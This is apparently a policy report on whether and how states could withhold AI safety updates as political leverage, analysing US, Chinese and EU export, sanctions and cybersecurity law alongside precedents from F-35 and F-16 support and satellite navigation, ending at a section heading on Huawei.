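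A licence can still keep some users out. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not grant rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Meta had held back similar models the year before, blaming unpredictable European regulation. A hobbyist in Lyon could ignore the licence, but a bank or ministry probably would not. Meta was withholding new models rather than fixes, but a developer could put the same clause in the licence for a corrected version.

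The developer can also stop publishing the weights of newer models. In 2025 Alibaba published the weights of many of its Qwen3 models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. If a developer made safety improvements only to its hosted models, everyone running the older weights would go without them, whatever their country. To single out one country, the developer would also have to refuse hosted accounts to customers there, or privately give repaired weights to customers elsewhere.

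If public releases stopped, deployers would notice, and they could retrain the model, put their own classifier in front of it or adopt a fix published by someone else. Few could match the original developer's work, because most lack its training data, computing power and records of earlier attacks. But a reasonably good classifier may be enough to reduce the supplier's leverage.

### The forms of delivery compared

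| Form of delivery | Who installs a fix | Can the supplier leave out one country? | Would the deployer notice? | What still works if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The supplier | Yes, by account or region | Only by running tests and comparing results with customers elsewhere | The model with its old safeguards, or nothing if the supplier closes the service |
| Customer's or national cloud | The cloud company or local operator, sometimes with the deployer's approval | Yes, and ordinary regional delays would provide cover | It would probably notice a missing model, but not a missing classifier | The current version, until the cloud company retires it or closes the account |
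| Isolated deployment | The deployer or its contractor, after testing | Yes, by not delivering | It would know that nothing had arrived, but perhaps not what others had received | Everything, as delivered |
| Open-weight model | The deployer | Only by licence, once the fix is public | Yes, because releases are public | Everything, and the deployer can make its own repairs |

The premise holds for every form of delivery except open weights, where it is weak. A supplier's reasons for withholding a fix differ by form. A government that wants to pressure a hosted customer can order the supplier to end the service, which is quicker and easier to explain than withholding a fix. It cannot do that to a model on an isolated network, so withholding the next delivery may be its only remaining leverage. Withheld updates therefore matter most for the customers who have done the most to protect themselves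 against a cut-off.

### Chips, drivers and licences

A deployer with its own copy of a model still needs fixes for the software that runs it. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets packaged programs use Nvidia's AI chips. A malicious program could use the flaw to break out of its package and take over the machine, along with any other customer's model running there. Nvidia issued a corrected version of the toolkit, which deployers needed because changing a model could not fix the flaw.

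Nvidia's program for sharing one chip among several virtual machines has to obtain a licence from a server, and it slows down without one. Customers can run the licence server on their own isolated network, but the licences still come from Nvidia.

China has accused Nvidia of building more direct controls into its chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features.

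Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them, because hackers could exploit any such control. He was also arguing against the American proposals. Outsiders cannot easily verify such a denial because nobody can inspect every circuit and line of firmware in a modern chip. Anthropic at least had to defend its denial in court against an opponent that held the installed models.

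Even if Nvidia is right, Chinese companies running H20s still need its driver fixes. They are somewhat better placed than the users of an isolated model, because Nvidia puts most of its drivers on public download pages. If it blocked downloads from China, someone in another country could send them the files.

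## The laws a state can use to stop an update

Most suppliers would rather keep their customers' models repaired, so a government that wants a fix withheld will usually have to order the supplier to withhold it. To do that, it needs a law that covers the fix. The United States and China both have export control laws broad enough to stop some updates, though lawyers disagree about how much the American laws cover.

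### How American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which banned Kaspersky's updates, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to send something abroad has to answer three questions:

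1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover goods, software and technology, which here means information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. They leave out most software and technology that is already public.
2. Is the transaction an export? Sending code out of the country counts, and so does offering it for download abroad. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
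3. Does the export need a licence? Most ordinary software does not need one for most destinations. The answer depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without public rulemaking. The Commerce Department does not publish these letters, but it has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

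The letter that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 was of this kind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two powers that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second power is an awkward basis for an order that covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

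A letter would suit a government that wanted to make supply conditional, because it can apply to one company and the government can exempt whomever it likes. Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce sent another that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for one of the models. Commerce could use the same kind of letter to exempt a country that had made a concession.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

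Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls a model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The new category, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

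They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Rozenshtein and other commentators describe the rule as rescinded by then, but BIS did not formally remove category 4E091 until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The category was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, although Commerce relied on other powers.

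Under the 2025 rule, repaired weights would probably have needed a licence wherever the original did, because the computing used to train the original would still have counted towards the threshold. A safety classifier takes far less computing to train and would almost certainly have fallen below it. That control category no longer exists, and no standing rule applies specifically to model weights. A US supplier can probably send repaired weights to most countries without a licence, unless it has received a letter requiring one or the customer is under sanctions.

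### Whether using a hosted model is an export

BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use hosted software remotely was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that this applied only if users could not download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The June letter nevertheless treated access to Anthropic's models as a "release" of them.

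Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable was not an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill the model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

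This comparison works less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But a user of a hosted model doesn't receive object code either, so the essay's main argument still holds.

Rozenshtein also suggests that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. A model that tells a foreigner how to build a cyberweapon gives the user information that may be necessary to develop a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone make. Rozenshtein also thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. On this theory, a better classifier makes an illegal export less likely, so the government would have a reason to demand safety updates and none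 to stop them.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access to controlled items when their use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (quoted in Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July.

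Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That is reasonable, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. The bill might not settle the matter, and a court could still have to decide whether a finished AI model is a controlled item. The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for that.

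BIS has since acted on chips without waiting for Congress. Under its rule of November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule attaches this condition to the chips, which are undoubtedly controlled, rather than declaring remote access to be an export. It also covers software associated with the chips, so it may stop some driver and firmware fixes that these data centres need. Existing data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

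Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 and sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the June letter. It says that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no export classification covers access to a hosted model. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. It is unclear what has happened in the case since then.

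The arguments against Commerce seem stronger to most lawyers who have written about the letter, but this did little to help Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and it chose to negotiate rather than sue. The 2018 act also exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the court review that other federal agencies face. A government can therefore get a few weeks of compliance, which may be all it needs in a dispute, from an order that might not survive in court.

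### Whether a safety update is itself an export

No court or regulator seems to have said how these rules apply to a safety update on its own, so the following is this report's analysis. How the rules apply depends on how the update is delivered.

Repaired weights for an isolated deployment abroad have to leave the United States to reach the customer, so delivering them is an export on any reading of the rules. The same is true of a new classifier, which is software. Neither needs a licence by default, but a letter could require one. A letter that named a model would presumably cover a repaired version, but might not cover a separate classifier or a successor with a new name.

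An update to a national cloud is also an export if the cloud's computers are abroad. A supplier that copies new weights from California to its own servers in Frankfurt is exporting them, even though no customer receives the files.

**Models hosted in the United States.** When the supplier retrains a classifier on its own servers, only the model's answers cross the border. Under BIS's older view, there is no export to prohibit. The June letter instead treats the customer's access to the model as the export, so an order prohibiting it would end the whole service. Under either view, the government has no obvious way to block the fix while leaving the model running.

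A corrected version of an open-weight model is generally outside the regulations once the developer has published it for anyone to download. To stop the update, the government would have to act before publication, which would keep the fix from everyone.

A private warning that explains how to repair a controlled model could count as technology, because it is information needed to use the model, but a public bulletin would not.

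Export law is therefore most useful against isolated deployments, whose owners are also the hardest to cut off in any other way.

The deemed export rule could also prevent a fix from being written at all, leaving every customer without one, including those in the United States. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5.

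### Sanctions and informational materials

A government can use sanctions to stop an update without deciding whether the update is an export. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the US president can declare an emergency and restrict dealings with foreign countries, companies or people. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services". A supplier barred from serving a customer at all would need a Treasury licence to send it even a classifier.

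The president may not use the act to block "informational materials", a term that covers publications, films and news feeds. Export control law has no such exception. Legion argues that Fable and its answers qualify as informational materials.

An earlier dispute shows how the exception can protect software updates. In September 2020 Commerce used the emergency powers act to order app stores to stop offering the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and updates to it, in the United States. A federal judge blocked the order hours before it would have taken effect, finding that it probably violated the exception because people use TikTok to share informational materials. Congress got around the exception in 2024 with a new statute that barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The United States has therefore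 made software updates conditional on a political demand, although, as with Kaspersky, the users who would lose them were its own residents.

How this applies to AI safety updates is again a matter of interpretation. A published warning about a jailbreak looks like informational material. A warning that the supplier writes specially for one sanctioned ministry is less clearly protected, since the exception covers only materials that already exist. The TikTok reasoning would do little to protect a classifier, because a classifier is a working program and people don't use a ministry's isolated model to exchange videos. The Treasury could probably block the repair but not keep the flaw from becoming public.

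### China's powers

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is in some ways better suited to stopping an update. It covers services as well as goods and technology, so Beijing would not have to argue that using a hosted model amounts to receiving it. Article 12 works much like an is-informed letter. The authorities can notify an exporter that an unlisted item may endanger national security or interests, and the exporter then needs a licence. A company refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the law makes the result final, so the company cannot go to court.

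Article 48 of China's Export Control Law allows China to take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese interests. If the United States stopped updates to Chinese users, China would have an explicit legal basis for stopping updates to Americans who run Chinese models.

China has a separate licensing system for exports of civilian technology. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its restricted list. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance was exporting technology services when it kept supplying its foreign companies with its latest algorithms. His opinion was not a ruling, but by his reasoning a stream of updates is an export in its own right. No American authority has clearly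 taken that position on AI. The same revision of the list added "AI interactive interface technology", which is vague enough to cover parts of a chatbot.

China also controls information about flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Nobody may give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. When a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4Shell flaw, Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains the affected software but was slow to tell the ministry, which then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months.

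China's vulnerability rules require a product's maker to fix a flaw promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves. They do not require companies to leave foreigners unprotected, but they do give the state early knowledge of the flaw and bar a Chinese researcher from privately warning a foreign ministry that runs the product. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules, since it exploits what a model has learned rather than a mistake in its code.

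On paper, China's powers to stop an update are at least as broad as those of the United States. They would be weakest over the open-weight models that many foreign users of Chinese AI rely on, though Beijing could still tell a developer not to publish the next version.

### European duties to supply updates

The European Union, by contrast, has made some security updates compulsory through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and generally provide free security updates. They must do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Since September 2026, they have also had to report to European authorities any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with an initial warning within 24 hours. China also requires early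 reports, but its rule includes flaws that nobody has exploited.

The act would normally cover an AI model sold as software for a company's own computers, but mostly not a chatbot that people use through a website, because it covers remote services only when a product needs them to function. It also leaves out products made exclusively for defence or national security. A supplier could also argue, as in China, that a jailbreak is not legally a vulnerability.

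The EU's AI Act deals more directly with AI but is less specific about updates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, reduce any "systemic risks" to the EU, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider that knew of a dangerous jailbreak and left European users exposed to it would struggle to show that it had met these duties. But the act does not entitle a particular ministry to a particular fix. If a provider fails to comply, the European Commission can fine it, require it to reduce the risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal would protect the public, but it would affect a deployer in much the same way as an access cut-off. This act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European law gives the least protection to the isolated government deployments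 that an export order would affect most.

### When two states give opposite orders

Suppose the US government forbids an American supplier to send repaired weights to Europe, while European law requires the supplier to fix the flaw. The supplier can apply for a US licence and ask European regulators for more time. If it gets no licence, it will almost certainly obey the US government, because the American penalties are harsher. Wilful violations of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, while a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The supplier might then withdraw the product from Europe to limit its liability, but that would not repair the copies already running there.

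Governments have tried to change this calculation with laws against obeying foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Iran and Cuba. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank, Bank Melli. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a court could annul a termination made to comply with the sanctions, but had to weigh whether annulment would cost the company disproportionately. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The statute does not list the Export Control Reform Act, so the EU would have to add that act before the statute could apply to an order blocking AI updates.

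China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a foreign state's discriminatory measures against them. A chipmaker with large sales in China would have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit if Washington told it to stop supplying driver fixes, but an AI company with no staff, assets or customers there could mostly ignore the law.

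## Precedents in military equipment and satellite navigation

Many countries fly American fighters that need data, software and spare parts from the United States for as long as they remain in service. The US government has several times cut back that support, or threatened to, during political disputes, and in a few of them it openly said what it wanted in return.

### What the F-35 needs from the United States

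The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin. Each aircraft carries a mission data file, which helps it recognise threats such as radars and surface-to-air missiles, show the pilot how to counter them, and plan a route on which enemy radars are least likely to detect it.

Engineers test each file in a laboratory where simulators feed imitation radar signals into real aircraft equipment. According to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, pilots review their recordings after flights and report how well the file worked, and the engineers revise it. How often a file needs replacing therefore depends largely on how often the other side changes its radars and missiles.

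A computer network called ALIS manages maintenance and spare parts. Crews also use it to load mission data before a flight and download sensor recordings afterwards. A newer network called ODIN is gradually replacing it.

TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* predicts that an F-35 fleet cut off from American support would soon become unusable. Many electronic components come sealed, and foreign operators have to send them to designated facilities for repair. An air force could keep some jets flying for a while with stored parts and parts taken from other jets, but the jets' threat data would go out of date, making them easier to find and shoot down.

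This prediction is plausible but untested, because no country flying the F-35 is known to have lost American support. The aircraft is hard to maintain even with that support. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 25 percent of the fleet could carry out all its assigned missions in fiscal 2025. Because shortages are so common, a supplier could slightly delay one country's parts and few people would suspect a political motive.

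### The kill-switch debate of 2025

In March 2025, after the United States suspended aid to Ukraine, newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked whether Washington could disable its allies' F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that it could. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use it in self-defence. Lockheed Martin circulated both statements to journalists.

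On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch" (quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*). By then Portugal and Canada, both US allies, had publicly begun to reconsider their fighter plans, and Breaking Defense (2025) described the statement as an attempt to reassure partners.

Nobody has produced evidence against these denials, but they cover only remote control. When TWZ asked the programme office how the United States could disconnect a partner, the office replied with a general assurance about its agreements. The Swiss department admitted that full independence would require Switzerland to develop every component itself, which the department considered unrealistic. A year later, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government similarly shifted its argument from a remote switch to updates.

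Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepted that the dependence was real but thought critics were focusing on the wrong part of it, because a country that also relies on the United States for munitions, targeting and long-range communications has bigger problems than its mission data. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, said the dependence was partly mutual, noting that the British arms company BAE Systems earned 42 percent of its 2023 revenue in the United States. That figure could equally be evidence of how much Britain would lose in a quarrel.

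### Partners who write their own mission data

Britain wanted its own laboratory for reprogramming the F-35. The defence writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says the United States finally refused in 2009, reasoning that partners would trust it to act in good faith. Partners instead work in a complex that the US Air Force opened in 2016 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* describes the staffing of three laboratories that support foreign F-35 customers. One has 40 British, 20 Australian and 30 American military personnel. Norway and Italy share the second, which has 15 of their own people and 35 Americans. All other foreign customers depend on the third, which has 40 American staff. The customers pay for everything, but US policy bars them from testing independently outside the continental United States, and only US citizens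 may perform certain tasks.

The British and Australian laboratory has since become a military squadron, which Canada is joining. It develops and checks the mission data files for all three countries, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*. This is good protection against secret withholding, because British staff would know if Britain's file were out of date. But it offers little protection in an open dispute, because the United States could bar them from the building.

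They would take their skills home, but might have no laboratory to use them in. Those skills also take a long time to learn. The first Italian arrived at Eglin in 2017, and the team had grown to eight by the time it finished its first file. Its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Alessandro Macculi, said the work would have taken much longer without American help.

Israel has gone furthest towards independence. TWZ describes it as the only operator with a deal to fly outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. It still needs spare parts from abroad, and the Air Force lists it among the countries that fund the Florida complex.

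### The jammers on Ukraine's F-16s

In August 2024, Ukraine began flying American-made F-16 fighters donated by European countries. The jets carry jammers, which transmit radio signals to confuse Russian radars. When the Russians change their radar frequencies, someone has to reprogram the jammers, much as a supplier has to retrain a classifier after people find a new jailbreak.

The US Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron prepared the first programming for the jamming system on Ukraine's F-16s. Its engineers had never worked with the system because American forces did not use it. They spent two weeks learning how it worked from Danish and Norwegian data, then wrote and tested a file at a partner country's laboratory. Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum* reported that the squadron planned to use feedback from combat to keep updating the system, under a formal military sale. The Air Force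 did not name the jammers, but Militarnyi's *US modernizes electronic warfare systems on Ukrainian F-16s* identified them as the AN/ALQ-131 and a Danish version of the AN/ALQ-162.

A customer may not know which fixes it needs. While testing jamming equipment for foreign customers' F-16s and F-4s, the same squadron found errors that nobody had noticed for more than 25 years, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *68th EWS brings EW support to warfighters around world*. If the squadron had not disclosed the errors, the customers would have had no reason to complain.

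**The suspension.** On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had a bitter public argument at the White House. The United States then suspended military aid and intelligence sharing from 3 to 11 March, by the dates in CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*, a paper from a Washington think tank. Reports soon appeared that the suspension extended to the jammers:

- Forbes reported that the United States had stopped critical support for them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025).
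- The defence website Zona Militar could not tell whether Washington had suspended this support or ended it for good.
- PISM's *U.S. Suspends Military Aid Deliveries to Ukraine*, from a Polish research institute, said only that the halt "may" cover electronic warfare.
- An unnamed Ukrainian specialist told Johnson, of the website 19FortyFive, that without American intelligence Ukraine would fall behind Russian changes.

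No American official appears to have confirmed publicly that the squadron stopped work, but the wider suspension and its purpose are well established. Fox News reported that aid would resume once Trump decided that Ukraine was showing a good-faith commitment to peace negotiations, according to OSW's *Americans suspend military aid to Ukraine. Day 1105 of the war* (2025). At talks in Jeddah on 11 March, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States announced it would immediately resume aid and intelligence sharing.

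If jammer support did stop, it probably stopped for about eight days. Nobody has shown that the squadron had a new file ready during that time, or that Ukraine lost an aircraft because it lacked one. The case therefore meets the test of a political condition much more clearly than the test that a fix already existed. It is also weak evidence of how much pressure a missing update can exert by itself, because Ukraine was also losing weapons and intelligence that mattered far more.

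On 2 May the State Department approved a possible $310.5 million sale of F-16 training and support to Ukraine (DSCA, *Ukraine*, 2025). The package included software upgrades, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Up to $350 Million in Ukraine F-16 Training, Support* (2025). That month the US Air Force was also sending Ukraine retired F-16s, without engines or radars, to use for parts (Losey, *US Air Force sending ‘boneyard’ F-16s to Ukraine for spare parts*, 2025).

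The White House made a similar threat in late 2025, when it said it would withhold further assistance unless Ukraine accepted a peace plan that gave Russia large areas of land. Zelenskyy rejected the plan but offered to negotiate a fairer one. The Euromaidan Press article *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* warned that another suspension could leave the jammers out of date, and that it was unclear whether Ukraine or a European air force could take over the reprogramming. Ukraine had yielded in March to a demand for a ceasefire, a fairly small concession, but it refused a demand for territory even though it still depended on American help.

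### What grounded Ukraine's aircraft

By September 2026, more than half of Ukraine's F-16s were reportedly grounded (Newdick, 2026, *Ukraine's F-16 Fleet Is In A Readiness Crisis*). Zelenskyy's explanation, given to the Financial Times on 1 October, was that about half the fleet was stuck in prolonged maintenance in Europe (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukrainian F-16 fleet faces grounding risks as European maintenance delays mount*). He also criticised the West's political will. Slow maintenance can ground a fleet without anyone making a demand, so low readiness is not evidence of American coercion.

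Friendly countries can pay for American support but cannot authorise it. In November 2026 the State Department cleared another possible support package for Ukraine's F-16s, worth $621.9 million (Singsit, 2026, *US clears potential $621.9m F-16 sustainment package for Ukraine*). Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway will pay for all of it, according to *Ουκρανία*, an article in a Greek aviation magazine (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). A country that owns American weapons also needs State Department approval before giving them to anyone else. CSIS pointed out that Washington could also stop Europeans from buying spare parts for Ukraine.

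Buying from other suppliers helps, but their governments can also withhold approval. Ukraine also flies a few French Mirage 2000s, which carry their own jamming equipment. The F-16s that Belgium promised Ukraine have a French system that detects radars and missile launches. In October 2026, Belgium was waiting for France to approve the transfer, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Will Receive Belgian F-16s* (2026). Belgium's defence minister expected approval to come quickly.

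That same month, Ukrainian drone crews found that their terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, lost their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, a limit too low for drones that chase Russian attack aircraft. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, suggested that the US military and ultimately Trump controlled such limits, but Trump denied ordering them. *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026), a blog post based on press reports, describes no political demand. If a target cannot tell whether the company or the government imposed a restriction, it does not know whom to satisfy.

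### Turkey and Venezuela

In 2019 the United States and its partners expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because it had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Washington wanted Turkey to give up the missiles, and it blocked delivery of aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for. Turkish companies also lost their place in the supply chain. Turkey kept the S-400s and continued developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. TWZ reported in March 2025 that talks about readmitting Turkey were continuing. Turkey had never put the F-35 into service, so its expulsion was closer to an access cut-off than to withheld updates.

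A second dispute with Turkey did involve upgrades. In 2021 Turkey asked to buy 40 new F-16s and 79 kits to modernise those it already had. In February 2023 a group of 29 US senators wrote to President Biden that Congress could not consider the sale until Turkey ratified Sweden's and Finland's applications to join NATO. Turkey's parliament approved Finland's that spring and Sweden's on 23 January 2024. The State Department approved the sale three days later.

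This is unusually good evidence that withheld upgrades can help win a concession. The senators stated the condition in writing, and the State Department gave its approval almost as soon as Turkey met it. But Turkey had also obtained concessions from Sweden, and it may have wanted the new aircraft more than the kits. In November 2024 its defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said Turkey would no longer buy the kits because its own industry could do the work. The United States probably could not use the kits as leverage again.

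Venezuela gave up on American support. It had bought 24 F-16s in the early 1980s, when the two countries were friendly. As relations worsened under President Hugo Chávez, he accused the United States of withholding spare parts. In May 2006 the United States banned all arms sales to Venezuela, citing poor cooperation against terrorism. It also objected to Chávez's ties with Cuba and Iran. Chávez did not change course, and that summer he ordered 24 fighters from Russia.

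The F-16s lasted surprisingly well. In September 2025, 19 years after the ban, American media reported that two of them had flown close to a US Navy destroyer in the Caribbean. The flight does not show whether their radars and weapons still worked properly. Their long service fits TWZ's view that more advanced weapons decline faster without support, since an F-16 from the 1980s relies far less on data from its supplier than an F-35 does.

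### How AI differs from a fighter aircraft

The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470 F-35s, according to the US Government Accountability Office (2025). That is few enough for the supplier to know where each aircraft is and who operates it. An AI supplier knows the same about its isolated deployments, but it cannot know who is running copies of an open-weight model.

Fighters also last much longer than AI models. AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* reported that the officer in charge of engineering at the British and Australian laboratory expected the lab to remain at the Florida base for at least 40 years. An air force that loses support must keep flying an ageing aircraft or spend years replacing it. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. An AI deployer can often switch to another model in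 months, so a supplier state has less time to use its leverage. But a model that stops receiving updates may become unsafe sooner than a fighter would, since jailbreaks can spread online within days.

Governments usually buy weapons under detailed written agreements. TWZ noted that deliberately grounding a partner's F-35s through the network would breach the contract. But allied users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even a contract does not always protect the buyer, since Turkey had paid for its F-35s and still did not get them.

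A government also has less direct control over AI updates. The US Air Force squadron that reprograms Ukraine's jammers is part of a group that provides electronic warfare support to 44 partners, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group*. Because the squadron belongs to the Air Force, the president can order it to stop. To stop an AI update, a government would normally need a private company to cooperate or a law to compel it.

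### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, resembles a hosted AI model in some ways. Foreigners can use it without buying American weapons or signing a contract with the US government, and they depend on the United States to run it.

From 1990 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, under a policy called Selective Availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. American forces, and allies given the codes, could remove the errors. The policy was meant to deny enemies accurate positions. It was not leverage, because the United States attached no demand that an ordinary foreign user could meet to have the errors removed.

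The policy caused problems for the United States itself. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, American troops had too few military receivers and used civilian ones, so the United States temporarily turned the errors off. Later in the decade, the US Coast Guard built a network of radio stations that broadcast corrections for the errors the military was adding. President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000 and said that civilian GPS would become up to ten times more accurate. He could do this partly because the United States had shown that it could deny the signal in a single region instead. In 2007 the Pentagon said its next generation of satellites would not be able to add the errors.

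Other countries still depended on a system that the US military controlled after the practice ended. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared being denied GPS. Washington had objected, partly because Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS signal, which would have made it hard to jam one without the other. The two sides agreed on different signals in 2004, and Galileo began its first services in 2016. Britain helped to pay for Galileo as an EU member, then lost access to its encrypted government service after leaving the Union.

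China approved BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis that Chinese accounts often give as its origin. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that the army lost track of two missiles during the crisis because the United States disrupted GPS. The United States never confirmed this, but the episode may have increased support for the project. BeiDou reached worldwide coverage in 2020.

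Europe is now responding in the same way to its dependence on American satellite data. *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that American restrictions on this data during recent crises have alarmed European governments, which are hurrying to build more of their own capabilities. The navigation projects suggest this will be slow. Galileo took 14 years from approval to first services, and BeiDou took 26 to cover the world. But most new phones can now use several navigation systems at once, so losing GPS alone would do much less harm to ordinary users than it would have in 2000.

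## Precedents in telecom equipment, business software and cloud services

Private companies write the updates for phones, mobile networks and office software, as they do for AI models. A government that wants to stop those updates usually restricts trade with a customer or a whole country, and leaves the companies to work out what they may still send. The United States and the European Union have done this several times since 2019. Some companies have gone further than the law required, and most of the customers who were cut off lost far more than updates.

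### Huawei and the licence for patches

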